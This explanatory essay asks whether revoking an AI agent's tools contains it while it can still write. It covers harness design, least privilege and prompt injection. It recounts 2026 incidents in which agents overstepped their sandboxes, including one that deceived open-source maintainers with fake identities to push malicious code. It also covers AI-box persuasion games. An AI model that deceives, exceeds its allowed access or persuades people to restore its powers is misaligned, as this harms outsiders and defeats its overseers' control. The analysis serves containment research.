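# Is revoking an AI agent's tools enough to contain it if it can still write text?

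## What tool revocation switches off and what it leaves running

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and equips with tools, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps instead of answering one question at a time. The tools might run code, browse the web, send email, query a database or pay a bill. When an agent misbehaves, its operators (the people who run it) can withdraw some or all of its tools and leave the model answering in text, which is called tool revocation. This appeals to operators as an alternative to switching the agent off because a model without tools looks like an ordinary chatbot, and because people may still need its answers. Containment means keeping a system's effects within limits its operators have set, whatever the system tries to do. It is harder to say whether tool revocation achieves this, because a system that writes to people still has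 effects.

Developers have already had to cut off tool use in a hurry. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or reach the internet through a tool. It soon restored a narrower path for executing code, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. Stopping a run goes further than revoking its tools, but OpenAI chose which runs to stop by whether the model had tools that could act. In September an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions, and the company again paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)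 reported. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### How an agent acts

A hypothetical company has an AI purchasing agent that reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against the company's orders and pays the ones that match. It has an email tool, a tool for reading and updating the supplier database, and a payment tool. The finance staff also talk to it in a chat window.

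*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, divides an AI agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach. The harness is the program around the model that reads its output and carries out its tool calls. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness more fully as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, maintains state and produces effects outside itself. The word "proposes" is accurate because the model only writes the tool call, and the harness carries it out.

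1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, together with a list of the available tools: the name of each, what it does and what inputs it takes. The model receives this list as text too. OpenAI inserts it into the model's instructions in a syntax on which it has trained the model, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers. For Claude, the interface builds a special prompt out of the tool definitions, as Anthropic's *Define tools* explains.
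2. The model writes. If the next step is to pay an invoice, its output contains a tool call, which is text in an agreed format: the name of the payment tool, the payee, the amount.
3. The harness picks out the tool call and checks whether the agent has permission to make it. In Anthropic's own apps, users can allow each kind of action, block it, or require approval every time.
4. If the check passes, the harness runs the payment code with the inputs from the tool call. The model has no part in this step and never sees the code.
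5. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which writes again. The loop ends when the model produces an output with no tool call in it.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A tool call is text, and it can move money only because a program is set up to execute it as a command.

Revocation therefore changes the harness and leaves the model as it was. The operators can drop the payment tool from the list in step 1, or have the harness refuse the call in step 3. (OpenAI's interface has a setting that limits the model to a subset of its tools, and another that makes it behave as if the developer had supplied none.) After either change, the model can still write "pay €48,000 to this account", even in the exact format of a tool call, but the harness won't make the payment. Anthropic likewise tells developers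 that a model can describe an action with side effects, but only a tool can perform it.

Telling the model to leave a tool alone is much weaker than revoking it, because the instruction changes only what the model reads. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, a study of agents that handle trade data, Lee and Lee (2026) argue that a rule can only be enforced at the "execution boundary", their term for the gap between what the model decided and what then happened. Protected data fields reached the model in 105 of 105 cases when the rule protecting them was in the prompt, and in 0 of 105 when software applied it at the tool call. Sensitive values outside the fields named in the rule still got through in all 7 cases they tried, so even enforcement in software covers only what someone thought to list.

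Revoking the database tool stops the purchasing agent from reading new data but doesn't erase what it has already read. Each new request carries the earlier messages and tool results, so that data, including bank details, stays in the conversation. The operators have to start a fresh conversation to remove it from the model's view. Some products also keep memory or working files between sessions, and a fresh conversation may load those again.

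How the company revokes a tool also depends on where the tool runs. The company's own harness executes the payment tool, so the company can block calls there. Anthropic runs certain other tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, where a single request can set off several searches before the company's program receives any output. The company can't block these tools at step 3 because it doesn't execute them, so it has to leave them out of the request.

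### Degrees of restriction

"Taking away its tools" can describe quite different measures. For the purchasing agent they work out as follows.

| Measure | What the operators change | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one tool | The harness refuses payments and nothing else | Email suppliers; alter a supplier's bank details in the database, so that the next payment a person makes goes astray |
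| Reduce tools to read-only | The harness allows look-ups and refuses changes | Read new invoices and records, and write to the staff about them |
| Remove all tools | The harness executes no tool calls | Answer the staff from its training, the conversation so far and whatever they paste in |
| Filter the text | A person or a program checks each answer before it goes out | Anything that passes the check |
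| Shut the model down | The harness sends it no more requests | Nothing new, though its old messages remain in people's inboxes |

Revoking the tool that did the damage may achieve little, as the first row shows. The agent made its odd payments with the payment tool, but write access to the database would let it misdirect money almost as well.

Read-only access is a popular compromise. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that an agent that can only read a database can be used far more widely than one that can write to a live system. But an agent with read-only access to email still takes in whatever outsiders send it, which can include instructions. Removing the email tool altogether stops those messages from reaching the agent through it.

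*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a design from the bank Barclays for supervising agents, includes both tool revocation and read-only substitutes in a graded series of responses. It also includes a measure missing from the table, moving the agent into a controlled environment where its tool calls return realistic but inert results, so that operators can watch what it would have done. Termination comes last, since killing a trading agent halfway through its work may leave the bank with unhedged positions. If an agent has handed part of its work to subagents, operators must also revoke those agents' tools. The design is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. In a test on 1,033 scenarios generated by a language model, the system detected nearly every violation but blocked only about 58% of the attempts while they were under way.

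The other measures in the table limit what the agent is able to do, whereas a text filter has to interpret what a passage means and will sometimes get it wrong. In its own engineering, Anthropic distinguishes between sandboxes and network controls, which set a hard boundary, and classifiers, system prompts and training, which only shape what a model tends to do. One such classifier, which screens the actions of the company's programming agent Claude Code, catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviour before it takes effect. That rate is useful in a second line of defence but too low for the classifier to be the only one.

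### The routes that stay open

Now suppose a clerk notices several payments to a supplier nobody has heard of. The operators remove all three tools but leave the chat window running, because the agent has read all the correspondence on open orders and the finance staff keep needing to ask it questions.

Without its tools, the agent can't move money, write to anyone outside the company, read new invoices, or look up or change a record. It also can't keep working on its own. One request could previously set off a long chain of actions with no person involved, but now the agent stops after each answer and does nothing until somebody writes to it again. It can do further harm only through the text channel, the route by which its words still reach people or programs, and only as fast as they read those words.

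Four routes run through that channel.

Some text, such as working malware or instructions for making a weapon, does harm without deceiving its reader. The purchasing agent can do less serious harm of this kind. Its conversation contains suppliers' account numbers and contract prices, which it can reveal to an employee who shouldn't have them. It can also write that employee a convincing false invoice. This kind of harm requires a reader who will use the text, and it is limited to what that reader can do with it.

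Other text works by persuading a reader to do something they would not otherwise have done. For example, an agent whose payment tool has been removed can tell a clerk that a €48,000 invoice is overdue and that the supplier has changed banks. The clerk, who is authorised to make payments, then makes the one the agent no longer can. Lee and Lee describe the same structure in the sharing of trade data, where an agent drafts the policies that govern access and a human approves them. The agent cannot publish a policy, so what they call the authorization channel is closed. The influence channel, through which the agent writes the text that an authorised person will approve, stays open. When they made 90 test edits to one agreement, 75 changed what the agreement permitted or required. That figure measures how much would change if the approver let everything through, not how often a real approver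 would do so. Lee and Lee assume that the approver is honest but has limited attention.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers' attention runs out. Claude Code used to require users' permission at each step, and Anthropic found that they approved about 93% of the requests. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also reports that users gave each request less attention as they saw more of them. A clerk who gets forty payment recommendations a day from the purchasing agent is in a similar position.

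The agent may also persuade an operator to restore its tools. Suppose the head of finance asks the agent what went wrong. It replies that a duplicate database entry caused the odd payments, that someone has since corrected the entry, and that the month-end run will fail unless the payment tool is restored by Thursday. If she believes this and restores the tool, the agent can move money again without going through a clerk. This is more serious than persuading a clerk to make one payment, because it can remove the restriction meant to limit all payments.

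The last route needs no human reader, because other software may act on what the model writes. Suppose the company's ordering system scans the chat log for phrases such as "order 1182 approved" and releases the goods when it finds one. Nobody listed that script among the agent's tools, so nobody revoked it, yet like a harness it reads the model's text and carries out the orders in it. Such programs are common enough that Anthropic warns developers against them in its guide, which describes using a pattern-matching script to extract a decision from a model's prose as a sign that the decision should have been a tool call. The advice is sound for containment, since operators can find and revoke a tool call much more easily than a forgotten script.

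The reader could also be another agent. Anthropic reports that its staff once posted a malicious test prompt in Slack, the company's internal chat system, to discuss it, and a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text. Anthropic doesn't report that one did, but the episode shows how hard it is to know which people or agents are reading. A model's output could also compromise software that isn't meant to obey it. After the July incident, OpenAI began to require stronger isolation for programs that a model's output might compromise while they process it, which could include programs that only display, store or score that output.

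### Three sources of danger

How much these routes matter depends on why the agent sent the odd payments. Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents into misuse by a user, misbehaviour by the model and attack from outside. Any of the three could explain what the clerk found, and revoking the agent's tools may be enough against one but not another.

If an employee told the agent to pay a friend's account, the danger comes from the employee, and revoking the agent's tools stops the employee from using it to make payments. The remaining risk is mostly from text that is harmful in itself, since the employee can still ask for account numbers or for help with a false invoice. Whether revocation is adequate then depends on how much more harm the employee can do with the model's text than without it. For a dishonest clerk, the difference may be slight. Removing the payment tool does not stop someone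 who wants help with a biological weapon, because that person only wanted text.

The trouble may have come from an invoice containing a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads to turn it against its user. An agent that processes strangers' documents all day is an obvious target. Models have become fairly resistant. On one benchmark that Anthropic cites, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt along the way. Revocation helps a lot here because it removes the actions the attacker wanted and stops new invoices from arriving by email, though staff can still paste them into the chat. But the hidden instructions from the old invoice are still in the conversation and may keep influencing the agent's answers about that supplier. The operators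 also need to clear the conversation and any saved memory to have a sound model again.

The remaining possibility is that the fault lies in the model itself. It may have made a mistake, such as matching an invoice to the wrong order, and revocation deals with that well if staff check the answers they get. Or it may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers and operators did not intend. Clearing the conversation won't help then, because the tendency is in the model and comes back with every new conversation. All four routes stay open, and the model may look for whichever one works. Anthropic's engineers observe that more capable models err less often but find more inventive ways to reach a goal, often by getting around limits no one had spelled out. In their examples, the models were trying too hard to finish a task someone had set them. A misaligned model would share that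 ingenuity, but the examples are not evidence that current models want to harm anyone.

The finance staff will usually have to choose a restriction before they know which of these they face. They can't find out from a payment log. Anthropic notes that after hidden instructions have steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The conversation may reveal an employee's request or the text buried in an invoice, if someone has time to read it all. If neither turns up, the cause could still be an honest mistake or a misaligned model. The quickest way to tell those two apart is to ask the agent why it made the payments, but that relies on the channel the operators left open.

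## The view that removing the tools is enough

Once the purchasing agent has lost its tools, it can move money only if someone on the finance staff reads what it writes and acts on it. That person is slower than a payment tool, can refuse, and answers to the company for the result. Operators can also revoke tools quickly, question the agent while the tools are off, and restore them if the alarm turns out to be false. These are good reasons to think that removing every tool is enough.

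Hardly anyone fully defends the view that removing an agent's tools is enough to contain it. The arguments for it come mostly from computer security and usually concern a narrower harm, such as the theft of private data.

### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule of computer security, gives each user or program only the access its task requires. The purchasing agent has to read suppliers' bank details to match invoices, but it has little need to change them, so under least privilege it would never have had write access to the database. Revocation applies the same rule late, after the operators have stopped trusting the agent with the task. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend least privilege for AI systems in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They list it alongside auditing, monitoring and fail-safes, so they don't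 treat it as sufficient on its own.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy write in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) that "an agent without email permissions cannot send emails." They call this genuine enforcement, which fits the contrast Lee and Lee found between rules in a prompt and rules in software. OpenAI's guide for companies that run agents, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), also recommends controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. Revocation appeals to the finance staff mainly because they can stop the next odd payment before they know what caused the earlier ones.

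Kaptein and colleagues still think access control is incomplete because it usually ignores what an agent did earlier. An agent allowed to both read a database and send email can leak data through steps that each look innocent. Removing every tool prevents this, since no actions are left to combine. But they also warn that a restriction added after the fact can push an agent onto a path nobody anticipated. A model without tools can also still write text.

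Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, apply least privilege to each step of an agent's work. Their software sorts tools into low-risk ones, which only read, and high-risk ones, which change something. The agent normally has access only to the low-risk tools. It gets a high-risk tool for the step that needs it, after the software checks the call against the progress of the task. In one of their examples, instructions hidden in a file made an ordinary agent send money to an attacker. The attack failed when the software was running, because the agent had no access to the payment tool. They tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks. Attacks succeeded less often than against any of the benchmark's own defences, and the agent completed more tasks than it did unprotected.

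The design rests on an assumption about risk that they write down formally. Let *R*(*T*) be the risk of giving an agent the set of tools *T*. Then:

*T*₁ ⊆ *T*₂ ⇒ *R*(*T*₁) ≤ *R*(*T*₂)

In words, if every tool in one set also belongs to another, the smaller set is no riskier. It follows that *R*(∅), the risk with no tools, is the lowest possible. That risk may still not be zero, or even small, and Betser and colleagues never say that it is. Anyone who holds that removing the tools is enough must also assume that the remaining risk is small.

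The assumption is plausible if risk means how much an attacker can reach, as it does for Betser and colleagues. It is less plausible for harm in general. A purchasing agent that can no longer look up a supplier has to answer from an old conversation, and a clerk who relies on the answer may pay a closed account.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and a way to communicate externally. His warning is based on the fact that language models can't reliably tell their operator's instructions from instructions in the material they read.

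The purchasing agent originally had all three capabilities, so an attacker could send it an invoice with hidden instructions to look up every supplier's bank details and email them to an outside address. Without the database, the agent has little data to leak, and without strangers' invoices, it doesn't receive the instructions. If it can't send anything out, the data stays inside the company. Willison distrusts products that promise to detect such attacks, because a filter that catches 95% of them would count as a failure in web security. He advises users who mix and match tools to avoid combining all three capabilities.

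He claims to prevent only data theft. He treats tricking a model into writing something dangerous, such as a recipe for napalm, as a different problem. He also counts even a link for a user to click as a way for data to get out, so an agent with no email tool might still leak data through an answer on a screen.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of damage. It names three properties:

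- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes making a payment or deleting a file, so the rule covers destructive acts as well as theft. An agent should have at most two of these properties within a session. If the task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or the operators need another reliable check.

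Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with hidden instructions to forward the user's inbox. Its designers could guard against this by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, by running it in a test environment with no private data, or by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent's configuration can also change partway through a session. In a planned form of tool revocation, the agent might browse the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate with the outside before it opens internal systems.

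After revocation, the purchasing agent has [A] and [B] without [C], because its conversation still holds strangers' invoices and private data. Meta's rule permits this, and Meta claims that following the rule reduces the severity of security risks deterministically, meaning by construction and not just on average. Meta acknowledges that the rule isn't sufficient protection against an agent's mistakes or against help the agent gives an attacker, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Meta also classes misinformation in the agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome of prompt injection, which is reasonable for an email summary but less so when the reader is a clerk authorized to pay €48,000.

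Both frameworks also assume that the danger comes from outside the model. One of Meta's acceptable designs is a programming agent that can read and change a company's live systems, provided it takes in only trusted material. A misaligned model could do a great deal of damage in this design without any hidden instructions. In that case, revoking all the tools would help far more than the Rule of Two.

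### Readers who can refuse

OpenAI offers companies a measure that makes the argument from human readers more precise. An agent's maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. With its payment tool, the purchasing agent could pay out as much as the account and any limits allowed, but without the tool it can only complete a message. A clerk who reads the message then has time to phone the supplier, and has a reason to do so if they expect to be held responsible for a bad payment.

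This works well for harms that need a further act, but badly when the harm comes from what the reader learns. In OpenAI's example of an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies, requiring approval can hold back a reply, but it can't undo the reading of the records or stop them from leaking by another permitted route.

The argument also depends on how carefully people read. Kaptein and colleagues worry that reviewers given a lot of text and little time will approve it without checking, and the declining attention of Claude Code's users suggests that the worry is fair. Slowness also depends on the number of readers, since an agent in one finance office has only a handful of people to talk to, while a public chatbot may talk to thousands at once.

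### What the agents of 2026 used

The serious incidents at AI developers in 2026 fit the view well, because the agents acted by running code and using network connections. Weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, agents at OpenAI had obtained internet access they weren't supposed to have. According to *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), responders removed a compromised system and revoked credentials, but cyber evaluations resumed before anyone had connected the warning signs. *AI Safety* (2026) describes three incidents disclosed by Anthropic in which Claude agents had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online.

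The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the case most relevant to tool revocation. It was one of two testing organisations that reported models hacking during tests on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent tries to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure the most the models could do.

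In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 across nine of its 43 runs.

Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. AISI's timeline of it, reproduced in Willison (2026), covers more than 34 hours. The agent found an open-source software project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge, then submitted malicious code disguised as a fix for a crash. It couldn't add the code itself because a maintainer (a person who looks after the project) had to approve the change. To get approval, the agent created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and emailed both maintainers under invented names. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and timed the second account's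 endorsement to look like separate feedback. The maintainer refused the change.

AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. They found no real-world harm, but AISI says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance. The person who suspected the code had opened it in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly gained access.

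AISI offers several explanations for the agents' misbehavior. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In other runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Willison finds the attacks entirely unsurprising, given the open internet access and disabled filters.

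### Whether revocation would have stopped them

All 19 actions took place on the live internet, so an agent with no network access could not have taken any of them. AISI groups the most significant actions into four kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | What the agent relied on | What it could do with text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to insert malicious code into a public project | Accounts on a code-hosting site | Write the code and ask AISI's staff to submit it |
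| Deceiving and targeting real people | Email, public comments and a file-transfer service | Draft the messages, or try to deceive the staff |
| Planting instructions for other AI systems | Places those systems might read | Put instructions in its own answers, in case another system reads them |
| Leaving messages and accounts for other agents | A public site the agents shared | Nothing, unless other agents receive its output |

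This result strongly supports revocation, if it comes early enough. The actions began on 25 July and the alarm came on the 28th. By then the malicious change was public and the messages had gone out. Later agents had also found and reused accounts that an earlier one left behind. Cutting network access on the 28th would have prevented further actions but would not have undone any of this. AISI had to work with GitHub, the code-hosting site, to clean up and notify the people affected.

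In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later replayed the incident in simulation to test how far an instruction could have replaced the missing barrier. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then let the model carry on with simulated tools. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The researchers acknowledge that operators would normally put such an order in the prompt, so the figure may not apply to ordinary use. Even if an order usually works, though, it is a poor substitute for removing the connection.

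Practical obstacles also seem to stop some models when concern for harm does not. The same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples. When it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, such as failing to open an account. The reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which attacked rarely or never, mostly cited such barriers too. This supports removing tools, but it also suggests that these models might act more often where acting is easier. For a model without tools, the easiest remaining way to act may be through a person.

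The experiments also give reason to doubt how useful it is to question a model after revoking its tools. Six of the seven models in the replay frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the model that most often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning in favour of finishing the task. If the head of finance asks the purchasing agent whether it would ever pay an unverified supplier, a correct answer is therefore weak evidence of what it will do once it has the payment tool again. She can still use its answers as leads to check against the payment log.

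### From past harm to future harm

The incidents show that removing tools would have prevented a good deal of harm. They don't show whether an agent without tools would still cause harm, because the agents involved had tools throughout. AISI terminated its runs, so nobody saw what the Mythos 5 agent would have done with only a chat window.

Its behaviour does hint at how an agent might respond to losing its tools. The agent needed its code approved but could not approve it itself. That restriction held, so the agent put pressure on the maintainer, who could approve the code. The agent used network tools to reach the maintainer, but the purchasing agent would not need them to reach the clerk, who is already reading the chat.

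Public records probably also miss many harms of this sort. AISI's alarm went off because of unusual network traffic, and a misleading answer in a chat window produces none. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and related systems. In 36 of them, a person acted on what the AI had produced. Real harm occurred in 31 of those 36, which make up about one in six of the registry's 184 records with real harm. These figures don't show how often acting on an AI's output leads to harm, since nobody reports the many times a person follows sound advice. The registry also leaves out most cases of models being tricked into writing harmful text. Its compilers work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose. But even a handful of genuine cases would refute the claim that no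 harm comes without tools.

In March 2026, a Meta engineer seems to have exposed company and user data to unauthorised employees for two hours by following an internal AI agent's wrong advice. According to a second-hand account from Interview Kickstart, a training company, another engineer had asked the agent to help analyse a technical question on a company forum, and the agent posted its answer without asking permission. Revoking its ability to post might have kept the answer from the engineer who followed it. But the engineer who asked would still have received the answer and could have made the same mistake.

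The maintainer in the AISI case was dealing with a stranger whose code someone else had publicly called malware. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a harder hypothetical case, largely written before the incident, in which an engineer at an AI developer trusts an AI system because it has found real bugs before, and approves vulnerable code without checking it properly. A clerk who has worked with the purchasing agent for a year and seen it catch dozens of false invoices is closer to that engineer than to the maintainer.

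## The view that a system that can talk is not contained

If the only problem were one clerk who trusts the purchasing agent too much, the company could require a second signature and carry on. Several writers on AI safety think the problem is general, and that no system is contained while people read what it writes. They mostly had superintelligence in mind, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking. But most steps of their argument apply to any system that produces text:

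1. People keep a restricted system running because they want to read what it writes. If nobody read it, they might as well switch it off.
2. What people read changes what they do, which is why they bother to read it.
3. The readers hold the powers that the operators took from the system, or can give them back.
4. So a system that is persuasive enough can regain those powers through its readers.

The finance staff clearly read the purchasing agent's answers and are influenced by them. Some of them, such as the clerk and the head of finance, also hold the relevant powers. An intern who can't make payments is much less useful to the agent, but can still forward its messages to someone who can. Most of the disagreement is over the words "persuasive enough", because the argument doesn't show that any particular system meets that condition.

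### Leaks and escapes

The philosopher David Chalmers outlined a way to study a superintelligence without being manipulated by it. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about his talk, researchers would build the AI inside a simulated world with no way out, feed in nothing from outside, and go slowly. People could watch the simulation, but the systems inside must never learn how those people react, since they could use the reactions to work out how to persuade them.

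The purchasing agent's setup follows almost none of this recipe. Its model was trained on human writing, it has read the company's correspondence, and it sees every reply the staff type.

Chalmers himself came to think that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless", a judgment quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). If people observe the system, information from it has already reached and affected them, and if they don't observe it, they get nothing from it. He still thought imperfect isolation was worthwhile for early systems because it was safer than giving them bodies.

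This reasoning is sound, but under it any information that gets out is a leak, including a correct answer about order 1182. A contained system can still have some effects, and the finance staff want that answer. The argument doesn't show that a leak amounts to an escape unless the system can also talk people into things they would otherwise refuse.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "superpowers" that a superintelligence could have, including social manipulation, hacking and strategic planning, according to *Superintelligence 8*, notes for a reading group on the book. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win supporters and steer what people do. According to a summary of his chapter on control published by IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, Bostrom sees the people who type the questions and read the answers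 as gatekeepers who can be manipulated, so any contact with a person compromises the isolation. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reported that he accepted that restrictions could help early in development but put more faith in shaping an AI's goals.

Bostrom counts an AI as having a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that good at manipulation would be persuasive enough almost by definition. His conclusion therefore holds for such a system, but the finance staff can learn little from it about a model that writes somewhat better emails than they do.

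*On Controllability of AI* also discusses a mathematical proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that the containment problem is incomputable. Suppose a procedure could examine any program and its input and correctly determine whether running it would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program that first runs some harmless program *T* and then does harm if *T* finishes. Running the procedure on this program would reveal whether *T* finishes. It is a classic result in computer science that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the supposed procedure can't exist. But the proof only rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, as *On Controllability of AI* acknowledges. Someone might still establish that one particular system is safe, and a company doesn't need a general test for harm to make its harness refuse payments.

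### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, proposed a game to test the persuasion step. People had kept suggesting to him that developers could seal an AI in a computer with a single text channel to its programmers. When he replied that a superhuman AI would talk its way out, they said they could always just say no. In the game, he would play the AI, and another person would play the gatekeeper, who decides whether to let it out. They would talk for at least two hours in a private text chat, and he would pay the gatekeeper $10 if he failed to get out.

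Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July. The players had agreed on little beyond secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game, though he says he had already followed the ones for the AI player in both games.

Under those rules, the AI player can lie and use any form of persuasion in the chat, but can't offer or threaten anything in real life beyond the agreed stake. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. Neither does a smaller concession, such as a limited internet connection, even if a real AI could obviously use it to escape.

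The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up but can refuse for any reason or none, and can even drop out of character. The rules forbid consulting friends. The AI player decides what is true inside the game, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one and then supplies the results of any test the gatekeeper runs on it. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy so that sceptics could not read a transcript and decide that those words would not have worked on them.

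He reports his results in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!* He won both 2002 games. People then offered him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could persuade them. After checking that they could afford to lose the money, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. He has disclosed only that there was no clever trick to his method and that he "did it the hard way".

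Other people have since played, with mixed results. In 2013 the forum user Tuxedage reported winning once as gatekeeper and once as the AI, after losing an earlier game (*I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*). A later post that year reported two more losses. Before winning as the AI, Tuxedage had changed the rules to bar the gatekeeper from browsing other sites during the game or typing "k" after every message without reading it.

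*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, by Datawitch, describes a game between two housemates with no money at stake. Datawitch expected to win easily but gave in after about four hours. According to the post's summary of the rules, a gatekeeper who lasts two hours wins, so Datawitch could have stopped then and won. Yudkowsky's rules let the game continue if the AI player can keep the gatekeeper talking, and keeping Datawitch talking seems to have mattered as much as any argument.

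### How much the games prove

If the reports are honest, words can persuade at least some forewarned people to open the box. But the reports can't establish how often a persuader would succeed. Yudkowsky, who won three of his five games, calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if his opponents had been a random sample of people, that record would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

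The gatekeepers in the AI-box experiments were far from a random sample. For a time, Yudkowsky played only people who recommended boxing as a safety measure and said they couldn't imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. Those who offered him larger sums seemed to him merely curious. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage, also wanted to find out what kind of argument could work. One commenter on Tuxedage's post suspected that forum members lose because they take arguments unusually seriously. If so, a clerk who finds the agent's pleading tiresome might be harder to persuade than someone who has studied the problem for years.

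Published games also give a distorted count of wins. A commenter on Datawitch's post who had won as gatekeeper wondered how many others had won and never mentioned it. Tuxedage thought that AI players rarely win and at first knew of only two who had, Yudkowsky and Tuxedage, but added a third in an edit. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) says that others have replicated Yudkowsky's result, which is fair only in the sense that a few other AI players have also won.

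The secrecy rule makes the wins hard to interpret. A gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or given in so that a reported escape would make people take the danger seriously. Someone who read the log of Tuxedage's win confirmed that it followed the rules, which helps a little. One of Datawitch's commenters suggested having a trusted outsider read each log and report only whether explanations like these applied. The players have a reason to keep the logs private, since Datawitch would have spoken differently if other people were going to read the conversation.

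A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky or Tuxedage, who played the AI, so their wins suggest that it could win too. But because a human was playing the AI, the gatekeepers knew that nothing terrible would happen if they gave in. A person who has just watched an agent make fraudulent payments has a much better reason to refuse.

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI players' success rate at about half and finds this hard to believe, because the world would look different if a few hours of talk could so often break a firm commitment. A commenter on Datawitch's post compares the game to prison, where inmates talk to guards every day but seldom talk their way out. The comparison is a good one, but the inmates' failure may have more to do with how prisons work than with guards' willpower. A guard usually can't release anyone alone,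 and can report a suspicious conversation to colleagues, whereas the gatekeeper in the game decides alone and has nobody to consult. Yudkowsky proposed a version with a committee of gatekeepers but left it to others to run.

The game is also an imperfect match for tool revocation. Its rules favour the AI player in one way, because a real head of finance can check whether the month-end run will fail without the payment tool. They are also too strict about what counts as a win. The purchasing agent could do real damage without getting all its tools back if it persuaded the clerk to pay one €48,000 invoice, but in the game that would be a loss for the AI player.

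SoundLogic's later regret about releasing the AI may be the most useful detail for operators. When asked about the decision, SoundLogic no longer stood by it after "a fair bit of thought", and described having been in a kind of phase. A company could guard against decisions like this by requiring a day's wait before anyone restores a tool.

### Many conversations

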